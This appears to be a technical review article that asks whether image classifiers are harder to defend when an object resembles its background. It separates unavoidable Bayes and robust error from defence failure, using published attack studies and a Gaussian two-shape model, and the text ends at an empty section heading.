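# Adversarial Robustness When an Object Resembles Its Background: Task Difficulty and Defence Failure

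## What resemblance to the background and robustness to attack mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "hare" or "fox". Researchers have known for more than a decade that an attacker can usually make a classifier return a wrong label by changing the pixel values slightly, often too little for a person to notice. The changed picture is called an adversarial example, and a classifier's adversarial robustness is the degree to which its labels stay correct under such changes. Some evidence suggests that classifiers are less robust when the object is faint against its background. If so, there are at least two possible reasons. The classifier may be poor, or the picture may contain so little information about the object that every classifier would fail.

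A snowshoe hare illustrates both possibilities. *Seasonal coat-colour moulting phenology of snowshoe hares in a Yukon boreal forest* reports that the hares' white winter coats blended with the snow until the moult began in mid to late April, and that the mismatch peaked in early May. Suppose someone photographs the same white hare twice, once on bare brown earth and once on snow. A digital photograph stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. In this invented example, the coat is 120 steps lighter than the earth and 12 steps darker than the snow. The object-background contrast *c*, the difference in pixel value between an object and its surroundings on a scale from 0 to 1, is then about 0.47 in the first photograph and 0.05 in the second.

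An attacker may now change every value in both photographs by up to 8 steps, which researchers write as 8/255. This barely reduces the difference in brightness between the coat and the earth. But the attacker can remove the difference between the coat and the snow by lightening the coat by 6 steps and darkening the snow by 6. If a classifier then gets the earth photograph wrong, a better one could probably avoid the mistake, but this is much less clear for the snow photograph.

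### The attacker's budget

The figure 8/255 is a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change that an attacker may make to an image, measured by a stated norm. A norm boils a whole list of changes down to one number. Write δ for the list, with one entry for every colour value in the image. The two norms in common use are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

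The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker limited to an L∞ norm of ε can change every value in the picture by ε at once. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so under an L2 limit, a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. It fixed the attack budgets at 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and at 4/255 in L∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. An attacker who spreads the L2 budget evenly over the whole image can move each value by only about 2.3 steps out of 255. If the attacker changes only a small object, such as one that fills a tenth of the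 picture, each of its values can move by about 7 steps, close to the 8 that the L∞ budget allows.

To aim a perturbation like that, the attacker needs a mask, a map showing which pixels belong to the object. Experimenters also use masks to replace the background or to restrict where an attacker may perturb the image.

Croce and colleagues explain that researchers chose the usual budgets so that the true label should stay the same for every ordinary image within the budget. That assumption seems safe for the hare on the earth. It is in doubt for the hare on the snow, because if the attacker can make the hare blend into the snow, "hare" may no longer be the right label. The standard measures keep the original label regardless.

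### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and how people measure them

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every change within the budget. Because making no change is also within the budget, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, but it can be far lower. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

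Many papers instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacked images that end up misclassified. Some of them count images that the classifier already got wrong. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right before the attack and 45 after it. The success rate is 55% over all 100 images but 50% over the 90 that the classifier originally got right.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which means training a classifier on perturbed images chosen to raise its loss (the penalty for wrong or unsure answers). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim into one formula:

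$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its label, *D* the distribution of images and labels, θ the classifier's adjustable parameters and *L* the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which holds the classifier fixed and looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for this. It computes the direction in which the loss rises for each pixel value, takes a small step that way, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed images instead of the originals. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way was 46% accurate under this attack. By 2021 the top entry on the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues had reached 66.56% with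 a perturbation budget of 8/255, and 92.23% on unperturbed images.

All of these robust accuracy figures are estimates, because nobody can try every perturbation. An attack finds only some of the failures, and every other image counts as robust, although a stronger attack might have succeeded. The resulting figure is therefore either exact or too high. The overestimate can be large. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than 10% for 13 classifiers.

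A gradient-based attack failed on one CIFAR-10 network because the network's outputs were so extreme that its loss was numerically flat around most images, leaving the attack no slope to follow. Dividing the outputs by a constant made the attack work without changing any of the network's decisions. AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that a high score under AutoAttack may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that AutoAttack gives its user no way to tell which.

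A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a particular image. Proof methods that scale to large networks use approximations, and when these are too loose, the proof fails even though the image is safe. Certified accuracy therefore depends on both how robust the classifier is and how tight the proof method is, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes. The true robust accuracy is at least as high as the certified accuracy and no higher than the accuracy measured under attack.

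### Three forms of resemblance

The hare on the snow resembles its background in brightness, but an object can resemble its background in other ways. *Camouflaged Object Detection and Tracking* (Mondal, 2020) lists three kinds of resemblance: the object's brightness or colour is close to that of its surroundings, its texture merges with theirs, or its boundary blurs into them. An object that matches only in texture can be distinguished by its colour, and vice versa. When both match, shading may still reveal a solid object, and Mondal describes a method that detects the shading of a convex surface in front of a flat one.

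Even when an animal matches the texture around it region by region, small breaks along its edge can reveal its shape, according to *Disruptive coloration and binocular disparity*. Many species also use disruptive coloration, which Galloway, Green and colleagues (2020) define in *Finding a signal hidden among noise* as contrasting markings that create false edges within the body or break up the true outline. An animal with these markings can be hard to make out despite strong contrast inside its body.

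The contrast *c* captures only resemblance in brightness or colour. It has the same units as an L∞ budget, so a contrast of 12/255 can be compared directly with a budget of 8/255. Texture and outline are not easily converted to these units. A finely striped animal whose average brightness equals that of a plain grey wall has an average contrast of zero but is easy to see. An object can also be easy to find even when its statistics are similar to those of its background. *SeamCam* (2026) criticises an earlier camouflage score, based on how alike the features of object and background are, because that score can rate a cluttered scene as good camouflage when the target is easy to pick out.

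The phrase "adversarial camouflage" refers to something different, usually a pattern painted on an object to deceive a detector, as in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025). *Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses it for large perturbations that fool image classifiers while looking like natural stains or snow.

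### Finding an object and naming it

Detecting that something is present and naming its class are separate tasks, and camouflage can interfere with either. *Revealing the Concealed in Monocular and Binocular Vision* gives the example that people can tell a picture contains a face without recognising whose face it is.

In *Dissociating the effect of disruptive colouration on localisation and identification*, Sharman, Moncrieff and Lovell (2018) measured how long people took to locate an animal and to identify it. They showed 25 people a field of leaves with an animal shape in one of its four quarters. The viewers had to say which quarter it was in and whether it was a predator, such as a wolf, or prey, such as a rabbit. The researchers adjusted the display time until answers were right about 79% of the time. On a matching background, people needed about 0.07 seconds to locate a plain-coloured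 animal and more than 0.2 seconds to locate one with disruptive patches whose edges had been sharpened. When the researchers halved the brightness of the background, which made every animal stand out, people located all of them equally quickly but still needed longer to identify the ones with sharpened patches.

An image classifier only has to name the object in an image, not locate it. A correct label of "hare" therefore does not show whether the classifier relied on the hare or on the snow around it. An object detector must also mark where the object is, so detector results on hidden objects do not automatically apply to classifiers.

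### Errors that no classifier can avoid

Some pictures have no certain label even before anyone attacks them. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, show a photograph that looks like a cat and could just as well be a dog from behind. The camera lost the information that would have settled it. The best that any classifier can do with such an image is to pick the likelier label, and it will sometimes be wrong. The average of these unavoidable mistakes is the Bayes error, the lowest clean error that any classifier can reach on a given distribution of images and labels:

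$$R_0^* = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,1-\max_k\, p(y=k\mid x)\,\big]$$

If the likelier label has a probability of 0.7, that image contributes 0.3.

An attacker can raise the lowest error that any classifier can reach on the distribution. The unavoidable robust error, $R_\varepsilon^*$, is this lowest error when the attacker has budget ε. It also has other names, such as "robust Bayes error" in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026). Its definition doesn't depend on a network or training method, and some methods of bounding it from below hold for every architecture. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) reviews and extends these methods.

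Whatever robust error a classifier *f* has beyond this is its defence failure. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, use the same split, which in the present notation reads

$$R_\varepsilon(f) \;=\; R_0^* \;+\; \big(R_\varepsilon^*-R_0^*\big) \;+\; \big(R_\varepsilon(f)-R_\varepsilon^*\big).$$

The first bracket is the error that the attacker forces on even the best classifier, and the second is the defence failure. Suppose that a classifier gets 40% of faint objects wrong under attack, and that the lowest possible error is 25% under attack and 4% without one. Then 4 points are Bayes error, 21 are the error that the attack adds for even the best classifier, and the remaining 15 are defence failure, the only part that a better defence could remove. The 40% would be measured with a particular attack. If a stronger attack raised it to 45%,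 the extra 5 points would all be defence failure.

### What "intrinsic" is relative to

The size of the unavoidable part depends on the sensor, the set of labels, the budget and the distribution of images, so it is not a property of the picture alone.

The sensor comes first because it determines what information is available. Galloway and colleagues describe animals that match their background in visible light but not in ultraviolet, and cuttlefish that preferentially attack fish reflecting polarised light. Two eyes can recover a solid shape that a single flat image hides. A hare that is undetectable with an ordinary camera may be easy to detect with a different one. The labels matter too. The photograph of the cat that might be a dog is hard to classify only if the list contains both labels. If the single label "animal" replaces both, the photograph adds nothing to the Bayes error.

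With a budget of zero, the unavoidable robust error equals the Bayes error. As the budget grows, the error can only stay level or rise, because a stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can. How steeply it rises depends on the data. For L2 budgets, Zhang and colleagues found that in the worst cases the added error at first grows in proportion to ε if few images have labels that are close to 50/50, and more steeply if many do.

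The distribution is the easiest of the four to forget. If hares are the only animals photographed on snow in a collection, a classifier that answers "hare" whenever the ground is white will be right about every snow photograph, and no attacker with a budget of 8/255 can turn snow into brown earth. The unavoidable robust error on those photographs is therefore zero, even if the hare is invisible. If the collection also includes arctic foxes on snow, the same hare photographs become hard to classify.

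## Are faint objects easier to attack? The measurements

Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, scored 50,000 photographs by the size and texture of the main object and then attacked them all. The attacks succeeded about 13 percentage points more often on the lowest-scoring tenth. This is the most direct evidence that faint objects are easier to attack, but the score combines several properties of a picture, and resemblance to the background is only a small part of it.

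### Object Texture Intensity

Liang and colleagues had noticed two patterns among attacked images. Photographs of harps that survived an attack usually showed a larger harp, and murky underwater photographs of sturgeon failed more often than clear ones taken above water. They combined the two patterns into one score, Object Texture Intensity:

$$\mathrm{OTI}(x)=\frac{1}{C\,H\,W}\,\big\|\,m(x)\odot (f*x)\,\big\|_1$$

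Here *x* is an image with *C* colour channels, height *H* and width *W*, and *m*(*x*) is a mask that equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The filter *f* is the Sobel operator, which compares the pixels on either side of each point, so its output is large at edges and zero on flat areas. The filter runs over the whole image, and the score is the sum of the magnitudes of its output on the object, divided by the size of the image. An object scores low if it is small, smooth or both. Liang and colleagues made the masks with a saliency detector, a network that marks whatever stands out most in an image.

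The main experiment used transfer attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the target network and designs the perturbation on a different one, the surrogate. The surrogates were ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. Liang and colleagues ran six attack methods at an L∞ budget of 10/255 against eight undefended networks, using the whole ImageNet validation set. Attacks succeeded 13.39 percentage points more often, on average, on the lowest-scoring 10% of images than on a random sample. A random sample also contains low-scoring images, so the gap between the lowest tenth and the other nine tenths is slightly larger, about 14.9 points.

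The same pattern appeared in other settings. The difference was 13.55 points for perturbations designed on several surrogates at once. For targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong label, it was 6.79 points at a budget of 16/255. Against six adversarially trained networks it was 12.24 points, almost as large as against the undefended ones. Low-scoring images also needed smaller perturbations under attacks that repeatedly query the target network and adjust the image based on its outputs.

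Liang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a small or smooth object gives the network less evidence, so the image starts closer to the decision boundary, where the label changes. The second is that perturbations consist largely of fine detail, and an object with strong detail of its own can withstand them better. The query attacks support the first explanation, because the size of the perturbation needed to change an image's label roughly measures the image's distance from the boundary.

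The result for adversarially trained networks is the most relevant to whether some error is unavoidable. If the best-known defence leaves the difference almost unchanged, the difficulty may lie in the images, although there is also a more mundane explanation.

### Clean mistakes that count as successful attacks

Liang and colleagues count an attack as successful even if the network misclassified the image before the attack. *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (Pestana, Liu and colleagues) endorses an earlier argument that such images should not be counted, because attacks on them succeed by default. The problem is serious here because Liang and colleagues argue that small, weakly textured objects are hard to classify, but do not report clean accuracy for the low-scoring group.

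A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let *e* be the clean error and *q* the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into mistakes. Ignoring the rare perturbation that happens to correct a mistake, the success rate is

$$S = e + (1-e)\,q .$$

If *q* is the same for low-scoring images as for all images, the two success rates differ by (1 − *q*) times the difference in clean error. Suppose the attack flips half of the correctly classified images. Clean mistakes could then explain the whole 13.39-point difference only if low-scoring images had a clean error about 27 points above average, which seems a lot. But adversarially trained networks should resist transferred perturbations much better. If the attack flips only one in ten of their correct answers, a difference in clean error of 13.6 points is enough to explain the whole 12.24-point difference.

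The strongest apparent evidence that faint objects are intrinsically harder to classify under attack may therefore mostly reflect that they are hard to classify even without one. Liang and colleagues have published their code, and recomputing the success rates on only the images that each target network classifies correctly without an attack would settle this.

The measurements also come from single runs. This is a smaller worry because the lowest tenth holds 5,000 images, so the standard error of a rate measured on it is at most 0.7 points. A repeat would be unlikely to erase a 13-point difference, although using different networks might change it.

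### Size, texture and resemblance

Even a perfectly measured difference in vulnerability would not show which property of the images causes it. Liang and colleagues also ranked the images separately by the two parts of their combined score, the object's share of the picture and edge strength over the whole picture. The combined score identified vulnerable images best, but area alone generally did better than edge strength alone, so a good part of the effect may come from size. For example, a distant hare on bare earth would score low even though nothing hides it.

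The Sobel filter is three pixels wide, so an object's resemblance to its background affects the score only along the object's outline. In a square object 100 pixels across, only 396 of the 10,000 pixels lie on the outline. A plain white mug on a black table is easy to see but gets a low score for its size, while a moth with mottled wings on equally mottled bark gets a high score. If resemblance does make attacks easier, the score ranks these two pictures in the wrong order.

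The saliency detector is a further complication because it marks what stands out, and a camouflaged object by definition does not. The detector may mark something else or nothing at all, and an empty mask scores zero whatever the object looks like. The lowest tenth may therefore include some truly camouflaged objects by accident, along with pictures on which the detector failed for unrelated reasons. Liang and colleagues justify using the detector by arguing that the labelled object in ImageNet is usually the salient one. This is reasonable, but it also suggests that ImageNet contains few camouflaged objects.

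In one experiment, instead of the detector, they attacked networks that trace polyps in endoscope images of the gut, using 200 images with hand-drawn outlines. At a budget of 4/255, the traced outlines were worse for low-scoring images. Polyp size is still a confounder, though, and a given number of wrong pixels lowers an outline's overlap score more when the polyp is small.

### Earlier rankings of images by difficulty

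Before Liang and colleagues, other researchers tried to rank images by how easily an attacker can change their labels. The methods that Liang and colleagues review all rely on a trained network. Raina and Gales (2023) found the smallest perturbation that changed a network's answer and trained a second network to predict whether an image was vulnerable. A method from 2025 counts the entries of the loss gradient that are close to zero. Object Texture Intensity needs no classifier, so it comes closer to measuring a property of the picture.

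Pestana and colleagues collected images that are hard to attack. They downloaded about a million photographs from Flickr and kept the 434,337 that three ImageNet networks all classified correctly. They then attacked each network directly, using projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6/255. Only 15,554 images, or 3.6%, kept their correct label on all three networks. With a larger budget of 0.04, ResNet-50 classified only about 18% of these images correctly.

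They also proposed three scores for whole datasets: the share of images that survive a given attack, the smallest budget at which a chosen share of images fails, and the share that a defence recovers. These scores measure how hard a dataset is to attack but do not explain why.

To look for a cause, Pestana and colleagues computed 72 texture statistics for each hard-to-attack image and for an equal number of easy-to-attack ones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, sorted the images into the two groups from these statistics with 75% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The most useful statistic was dissimilarity, the average difference in grey level between neighbouring pixels. Images with higher dissimilarity were more likely to be easy to attack.

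This is the opposite of what Liang and colleagues found. Background clutter alone cannot explain the conflict, because the whole-image version of their score also linked weak texture to successful attacks. The experiments also differ in that Pestana and colleagues attacked the networks directly instead of by transfer, and their robust images are an extreme 3.6% subset. That subset is spread unevenly across the labels, with no images from 396 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the texture statistics may partly reflect the kinds of object in it. It would be premature to treat weak texture as an established cause of vulnerability.

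### Digits laid over photographs

An older experiment did change contrast, although for a different purpose. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to know whether robustness depends on the images a network learns from or on the question it has to answer. They avoided the problem of clean mistakes by dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy. Their measure is

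$$R=\frac{1}{f(0)\,\varepsilon_1}\int_0^{\varepsilon_1} f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon ,$$

where *f*(ε) is accuracy at budget ε and the largest budget ε₁ is 0.3. *R* is 1 if the attack never lowers accuracy, and close to 0 if accuracy vanishes at once.

Kunhardt and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black, and on blends in which each pixel was the average of a digit image and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Blending halves the contrast between the digit and its surroundings and adds clutter. They trained 20 copies of each network and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step in the direction that raises the loss. *R* fell from 0.52 on plain digits to 0.24 on the blends for LeNet, a small convolutional network, from 0.57 to 0.30 for ResNet-50, and from 0.31 to 0.15 for a fully connected network. Clean accuracy on digits was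 about the same with and without the photograph, so it does not explain the drop.

In all three cases *R* fell by about half, roughly as expected from the lower contrast alone. If the photograph added no difficulty, halving the contrast would have the same effect as doubling the budget. *R* on the blends would then equal the average normalised accuracy on plain digits over budgets from 0 to 0.6. For LeNet, the average up to 0.3 is 0.52. If accuracy is near zero beyond that, the average over the whole range is 0.26, close to the measured 0.24. If accuracy instead levels off at the 10% expected from guessing, the average is about 0.31, and the rest of the drop would have to come from the photograph's clutter. Kunhardt and colleagues tested neither plain digits at half contrast nor budgets above 0.3, so it isn't possible to tell from their data which explanation is right.

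They also trained networks on blends to name the photographed object instead of the digit. LeNet's *R* was then only 0.09, although the images came from the same distribution. The ease of attacking a picture evidently depends on what the network has to recognise in it. All these networks were undefended and the attack was weak, so the figures describe these particular classifiers and are little evidence about the best possible one.

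### Attacks on networks built to find camouflaged objects

If resemblance to the background makes attacks easier, they should be easier on photographs chosen for their camouflage. The largest collection of these that attackers have used is COD10K, which has 5,066 photographs of camouflaged objects, 2,026 of them reserved for testing. The networks trained on it output a mask of the object but not its class, so the results are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

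Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ATTACK-COSM*, attacked seven such networks at an L∞ budget of 8/255. They designed the perturbations on SINet, an early network of this kind, and then fed the same perturbed images to the other six. Some of the training images came from CAMO, a smaller collection, but all the test images came from COD10K. The table gives the S-measure, which measures how well the predicted mask matches the structure of the true one, with 1 as a perfect match.

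| Network | Attack | Clean | After one step | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINet | direct | 0.778 | 0.709 | 0.282 |
| LSRNet | transferred | 0.811 | 0.718 | 0.360 |
| JCSOD | transferred | 0.817 | 0.741 | 0.420 |
| PFNet | transferred | 0.801 | 0.728 | 0.440 |
| POPNet | transferred | 0.851 | 0.704 | 0.656 |
| C2FNet | transferred | 0.808 | 0.735 | 0.667 |
| BGNet | transferred | 0.831 | 0.752 | 0.691 |

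SINet's score falls sharply, but several details count against camouflage as the cause. The other six networks received the same perturbed photographs, yet their scores after 40 steps range from 0.360 to 0.691. The three lowest scores come from networks built on ResNet-50, and the three highest from networks built on a variant, Res2Net-50. Because the photographs were the same, the spread must come from differences between the networks and in how well the perturbation transfers to them.

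The attack on SINet worked mainly by making the network mark large areas of empty scenery as "object", rather than by hiding the animal. Li and colleagues observed that it easily turned background into "object" but had trouble doing the reverse. They traced this to the network's raw outputs, which were around 20 on objects and only around −5 on backgrounds. The dividing line was zero, so an attacker had to change the output much less to flip background than to flip an object.

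Li and colleagues did not test easily visible objects for comparison, and ordinary segmentation networks also fail under attack. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024), an undefended network that labelled 91.81% of pixels correctly on clean images fell to 0% under the strongest attacks. Some adversarially trained networks in the same comparison kept more than 40% under every attack, but their clean accuracy was lower, at about 80%. Li and colleagues tested no defended networks and left defences to future work. A large part of the fall on COD10K could thus be the same defence failure seen in ordinary segmentation networks.

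Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context-aware target texture perturbation attack for concealed object detection*, targeted the resemblance more directly. Their attack builds the perturbation from the background's texture to disrupt the differences that reveal the object. It lowered detectors' performance by up to 40% without access to their internals. This shows that an attacker can exploit resemblance, but the maximum reduction does not show whether detection performance fell more for well-hidden objects than for poorly hidden ones.

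The usual scores would not reveal an effect of resemblance either. *Context-measure* (2025) points out that they compare the predicted mask with the true one without accounting for the surroundings. Two animals can receive the same score even if one is far better hidden. To test for the effect, researchers would have to measure how closely the object resembles its background in each photograph and sort the attack results by that measurement.

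Natural disturbances offer a clue to what that might show. In *COD10K-C*, Sayem (2026) degraded the COD10K test images in eight ways, at five strengths each, and measured how well the predicted masks overlapped the true ones. SINet-v2, a successor to SINet, scored 0.734 on clean images. Reducing the contrast of the whole image, to as little as 30% of the original, lowered its average score only to 0.729. Random noise lowered it to 0.566 and motion blur to 0.549.

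Contrast may matter more than this result suggests. Reducing the contrast of a whole picture shrinks every difference in it by the same factor, so the pattern that distinguishes the animal from its surroundings survives. But noise and an attacker's budget stay the same size. If the hare's coat is 12 steps darker than the snow, cutting the contrast to 30% leaves a difference of less than 4 steps, which an attacker with a budget of 8 can easily erase. Low contrast may therefore do little harm by itself but much more in combination with an attack, though this is a guess because Sayem did not run any attacks.

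### Vehicles painted to match the scene

Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, come closest to deliberately varying how much an object resembles its background. They rendered vehicles in a driving simulator with an ordinary surface, a surface optimised to match the surroundings, and a version of that matching surface altered to deceive detectors. The table gives average precision, a detection score where 1 is perfect.

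| Detector | Ordinary | Matched | Matched, then adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.479 | 0.247 | 0.137 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.556 | 0.452 | 0.218 |
| Co-DETR | 0.596 | 0.540 | 0.277 |
| GroundingDINO | 0.606 | 0.341 | 0.120 |

GroundingDINO takes the names of the objects to look for as text, so including it extends the test to a model that combines language and vision. Matching objects to the background lowered its score by 0.265 without an attack on any detector, and the adversarial changes lowered it by a further 0.221. Co-DETR's score fell only slightly from matching, and most of its drop came from the adversarial changes.

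These figures do not show that a matched vehicle is easier to attack, because Xie and colleagues set no fixed limit on how far the adversarial surface could differ from the matched one. Blending in seems to have constrained the attacker here more than it helped. On Faster R-CNN, a conspicuous pattern from an earlier method brought the score down to 0.120, compared with 0.137 for the blended pattern. When Xie and colleagues forced their pattern to stay closer to the matching surface, the attack weakened, and GroundingDINO's score rose from 0.120 to 0.323 at the strictest setting.

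The effect of matching did not carry over reliably to real objects either. Xie and colleagues printed the patterns on paper, stuck them to a toy truck and photographed it on asphalt. The matched surface lowered GroundingDINO's score from 0.922 to 0.864, but it raised YOLOv8's from 0.739 to 0.898. The test used only one toy truck, but it suggests that a surface that blends in for one detector may not blend in for another.

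None of these studies varies resemblance alone. A test that did so would keep the object, its size, its texture, the classifier and the attack budget the same, change only how closely the background matches the object, and count only images that the classifier got right before the attack. *Strategic Preys Make Acute Predators* (2023) describes a generator that could produce suitable images, since it makes objects in photographs harder to distinguish from their surroundings. Its purpose is to train better detectors, and "adversarial" in that paper refers to the contest between generator and detector. Replacing the background with plain white also changes the contrast, but it is a cruder method because it removes any clues that the background gave about the label.

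## How low contrast limits every classifier

None of the experiments so far varied contrast alone. This is easy in a mathematical model, and a simple enough model lets one calculate the lowest error any classifier can reach, with and without an attacker.

### Two faint shapes

In a simple model of the task, a grey picture has a uniform background and one of two equally likely shapes on it, a hare or a fox. Every pixel of the shape is lighter than the background by the contrast *c*. The shapes overlap and differ in only *N* pixels, some covered only by the hare and the rest only by the fox. The camera adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel. The classifier is given both shapes and their exact positions. Real classifiers have much less information, so the model makes the task easier than it is for them.

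Only the *N* differing pixels help to decide the label. The best rule compares each of them with the value halfway between shape and background. It adds up these differences for the hare-only pixels, subtracts the ones for the fox-only pixels, and answers "hare" if the total is positive. For a picture of a hare, each pixel contributes *c*/2 on average, so the total averages *Nc*/2. The noise in different pixels partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the total is only σ√*N*. The rule fails when noise pushes the total past zero, which gives a Bayes error of

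$$R_0^* = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{c\sqrt{N}}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

With *N* = 100, σ = 0.1 and *c* = 0.06, the noise in a single pixel is larger than the contrast. The error is still only 0.13%, because the weak evidence from each of the 100 pixels adds up.

### How much contrast an attacker can remove

An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can darken every hare-only pixel by ε and lighten every fox-only pixel by ε. This lowers each of the *N* contributions by ε and their total by *N*ε. If the same changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically shift the total by only about ε√*N*, a tenth as much when *N* = 100. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved a general version of this in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Linear classifiers, which decide by a weighted sum of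 pixel values, withstand random noise larger than the worst-case perturbation by a factor that grows as the square root of the number of pixel values.

Under attack, the average total for a hare is *N*(*c*/2 − ε), and the rule's error becomes Φ(−(*c*/2 − ε)√*N*/σ). This is the clean formula with *c* − 2ε in place of *c*. The attacker in effect reduces the contrast by twice the budget, because they can move both the light and the dark pixels by ε.

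So far this is the error of one particular rule, but no other rule can do better. Suppose the attacker always makes the same change, moving every hare picture towards the fox and every fox picture towards the hare. The result is a new pair of shapes with the same noise and a contrast of *c* − 2ε in the differing pixels. Even a classifier designed for these altered pictures cannot beat their Bayes error, which is the same expression again. The unavoidable robust error is therefore

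$$R_\varepsilon^* = \begin{cases}\Phi\!\left(-\dfrac{(c/2-\varepsilon)\sqrt N}{\sigma}\right) & \text{if } c>2\varepsilon,\\[2ex] \tfrac12 & \text{if } c\le 2\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

If *c* is at most 2ε, the attacker moves each differing pixel by *c*/2. All the differing pixels then have the same average brightness whichever animal was there, and the attacked hares and foxes are statistically identical. The pixels that the two shapes share are still as light as before, so a viewer might see that the picture contains an animal but not which one. The attacker needs to know the two shapes but not the classifier.

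The table gives the two lowest errors for *N* = 100, σ = 0.1 and a budget of 8/255.

| Contrast *c* | Steps out of 255 | Lowest clean error | Lowest error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 0.00003% | 3.1% |
| 0.08 | 20.4 | 0.003% | 19% |
| 0.06 | 15.3 | 0.13% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 16% | 50% |

From the first row to the third, the clean error rises by about one mistake per 750 pictures, which a small test set could easily miss. The error under attack rises from 3% to 50%. So even the best possible classifier can have near-perfect clean accuracy and perform at chance under attack. These results don't show whether that happens in photographs.

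The white hare from the opening example was 12 steps darker than the snow. This is below the 16-step threshold for a budget of 8/255, but above the 8-step threshold for the smaller budget that is usual on ImageNet.

### Published results for Gaussian classes

The formula is a special case of a theorem by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. They considered two equally common classes whose images follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same noise covariance Σ. The attacker chooses a shift *z* within the budget to bring the means as close together as possible, relative to the noise. The separation that remains is

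$$\alpha = \min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\sqrt{(\mu-z)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)},$$

and the lowest error is Φ(−α). The proof covers every possible classifier, neural networks included, and a linear one turns out to be the best. For an L∞ budget and equal, independent noise, the best shift moves each pixel by ε, or all the way to the midpoint if that is nearer. Putting a mean of *c*/2 in each of *N* pixels into the theorem gives α = (*c*/2 − ε)√*N*/σ, in agreement with the formula above.

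In *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) reached the same threshold for a single pixel by a different method. A cut-off midway between the two means is optimal as long as ε is at most half the distance between them. When ε is larger, the best classifier gives the same answer for every image.

A classifier that learns from examples can get close to the lowest possible error. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, constructed one that estimates the means and the noise from *n* labelled images with *d* values each, then calculates the best weights. Its error exceeds the minimum by an amount roughly proportional to *d*/*n*. In this model, enough data can therefore remove almost all the defence failure, but it cannot reduce the unavoidable error.

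The figure of 50% depends on two of the model's assumptions, one of which is that the two animals are equally common. If 80 pictures in 100 show hares, always answering "hare" is wrong only 20% of the time, so the best classifier's error cannot rise above 20%. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves that when the classes are unequal, the best classifier under an L∞ attack is still linear. But it is generally not the same classifier that is best for clean images, as Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues showed for L2 attacks in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020). An attack makes the pictures less informative, so the classifier should give more weight to which animal is more common.

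The other assumption is that there are only two classes. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three classes along a line, making up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. Without an attacker, the best classifier uses all three labels. Under attack, a classifier that never gives the middle label can have a lower error than one that uses all three, even though it gets every example of the middle class wrong.

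### Object size under L∞ and L2 budgets

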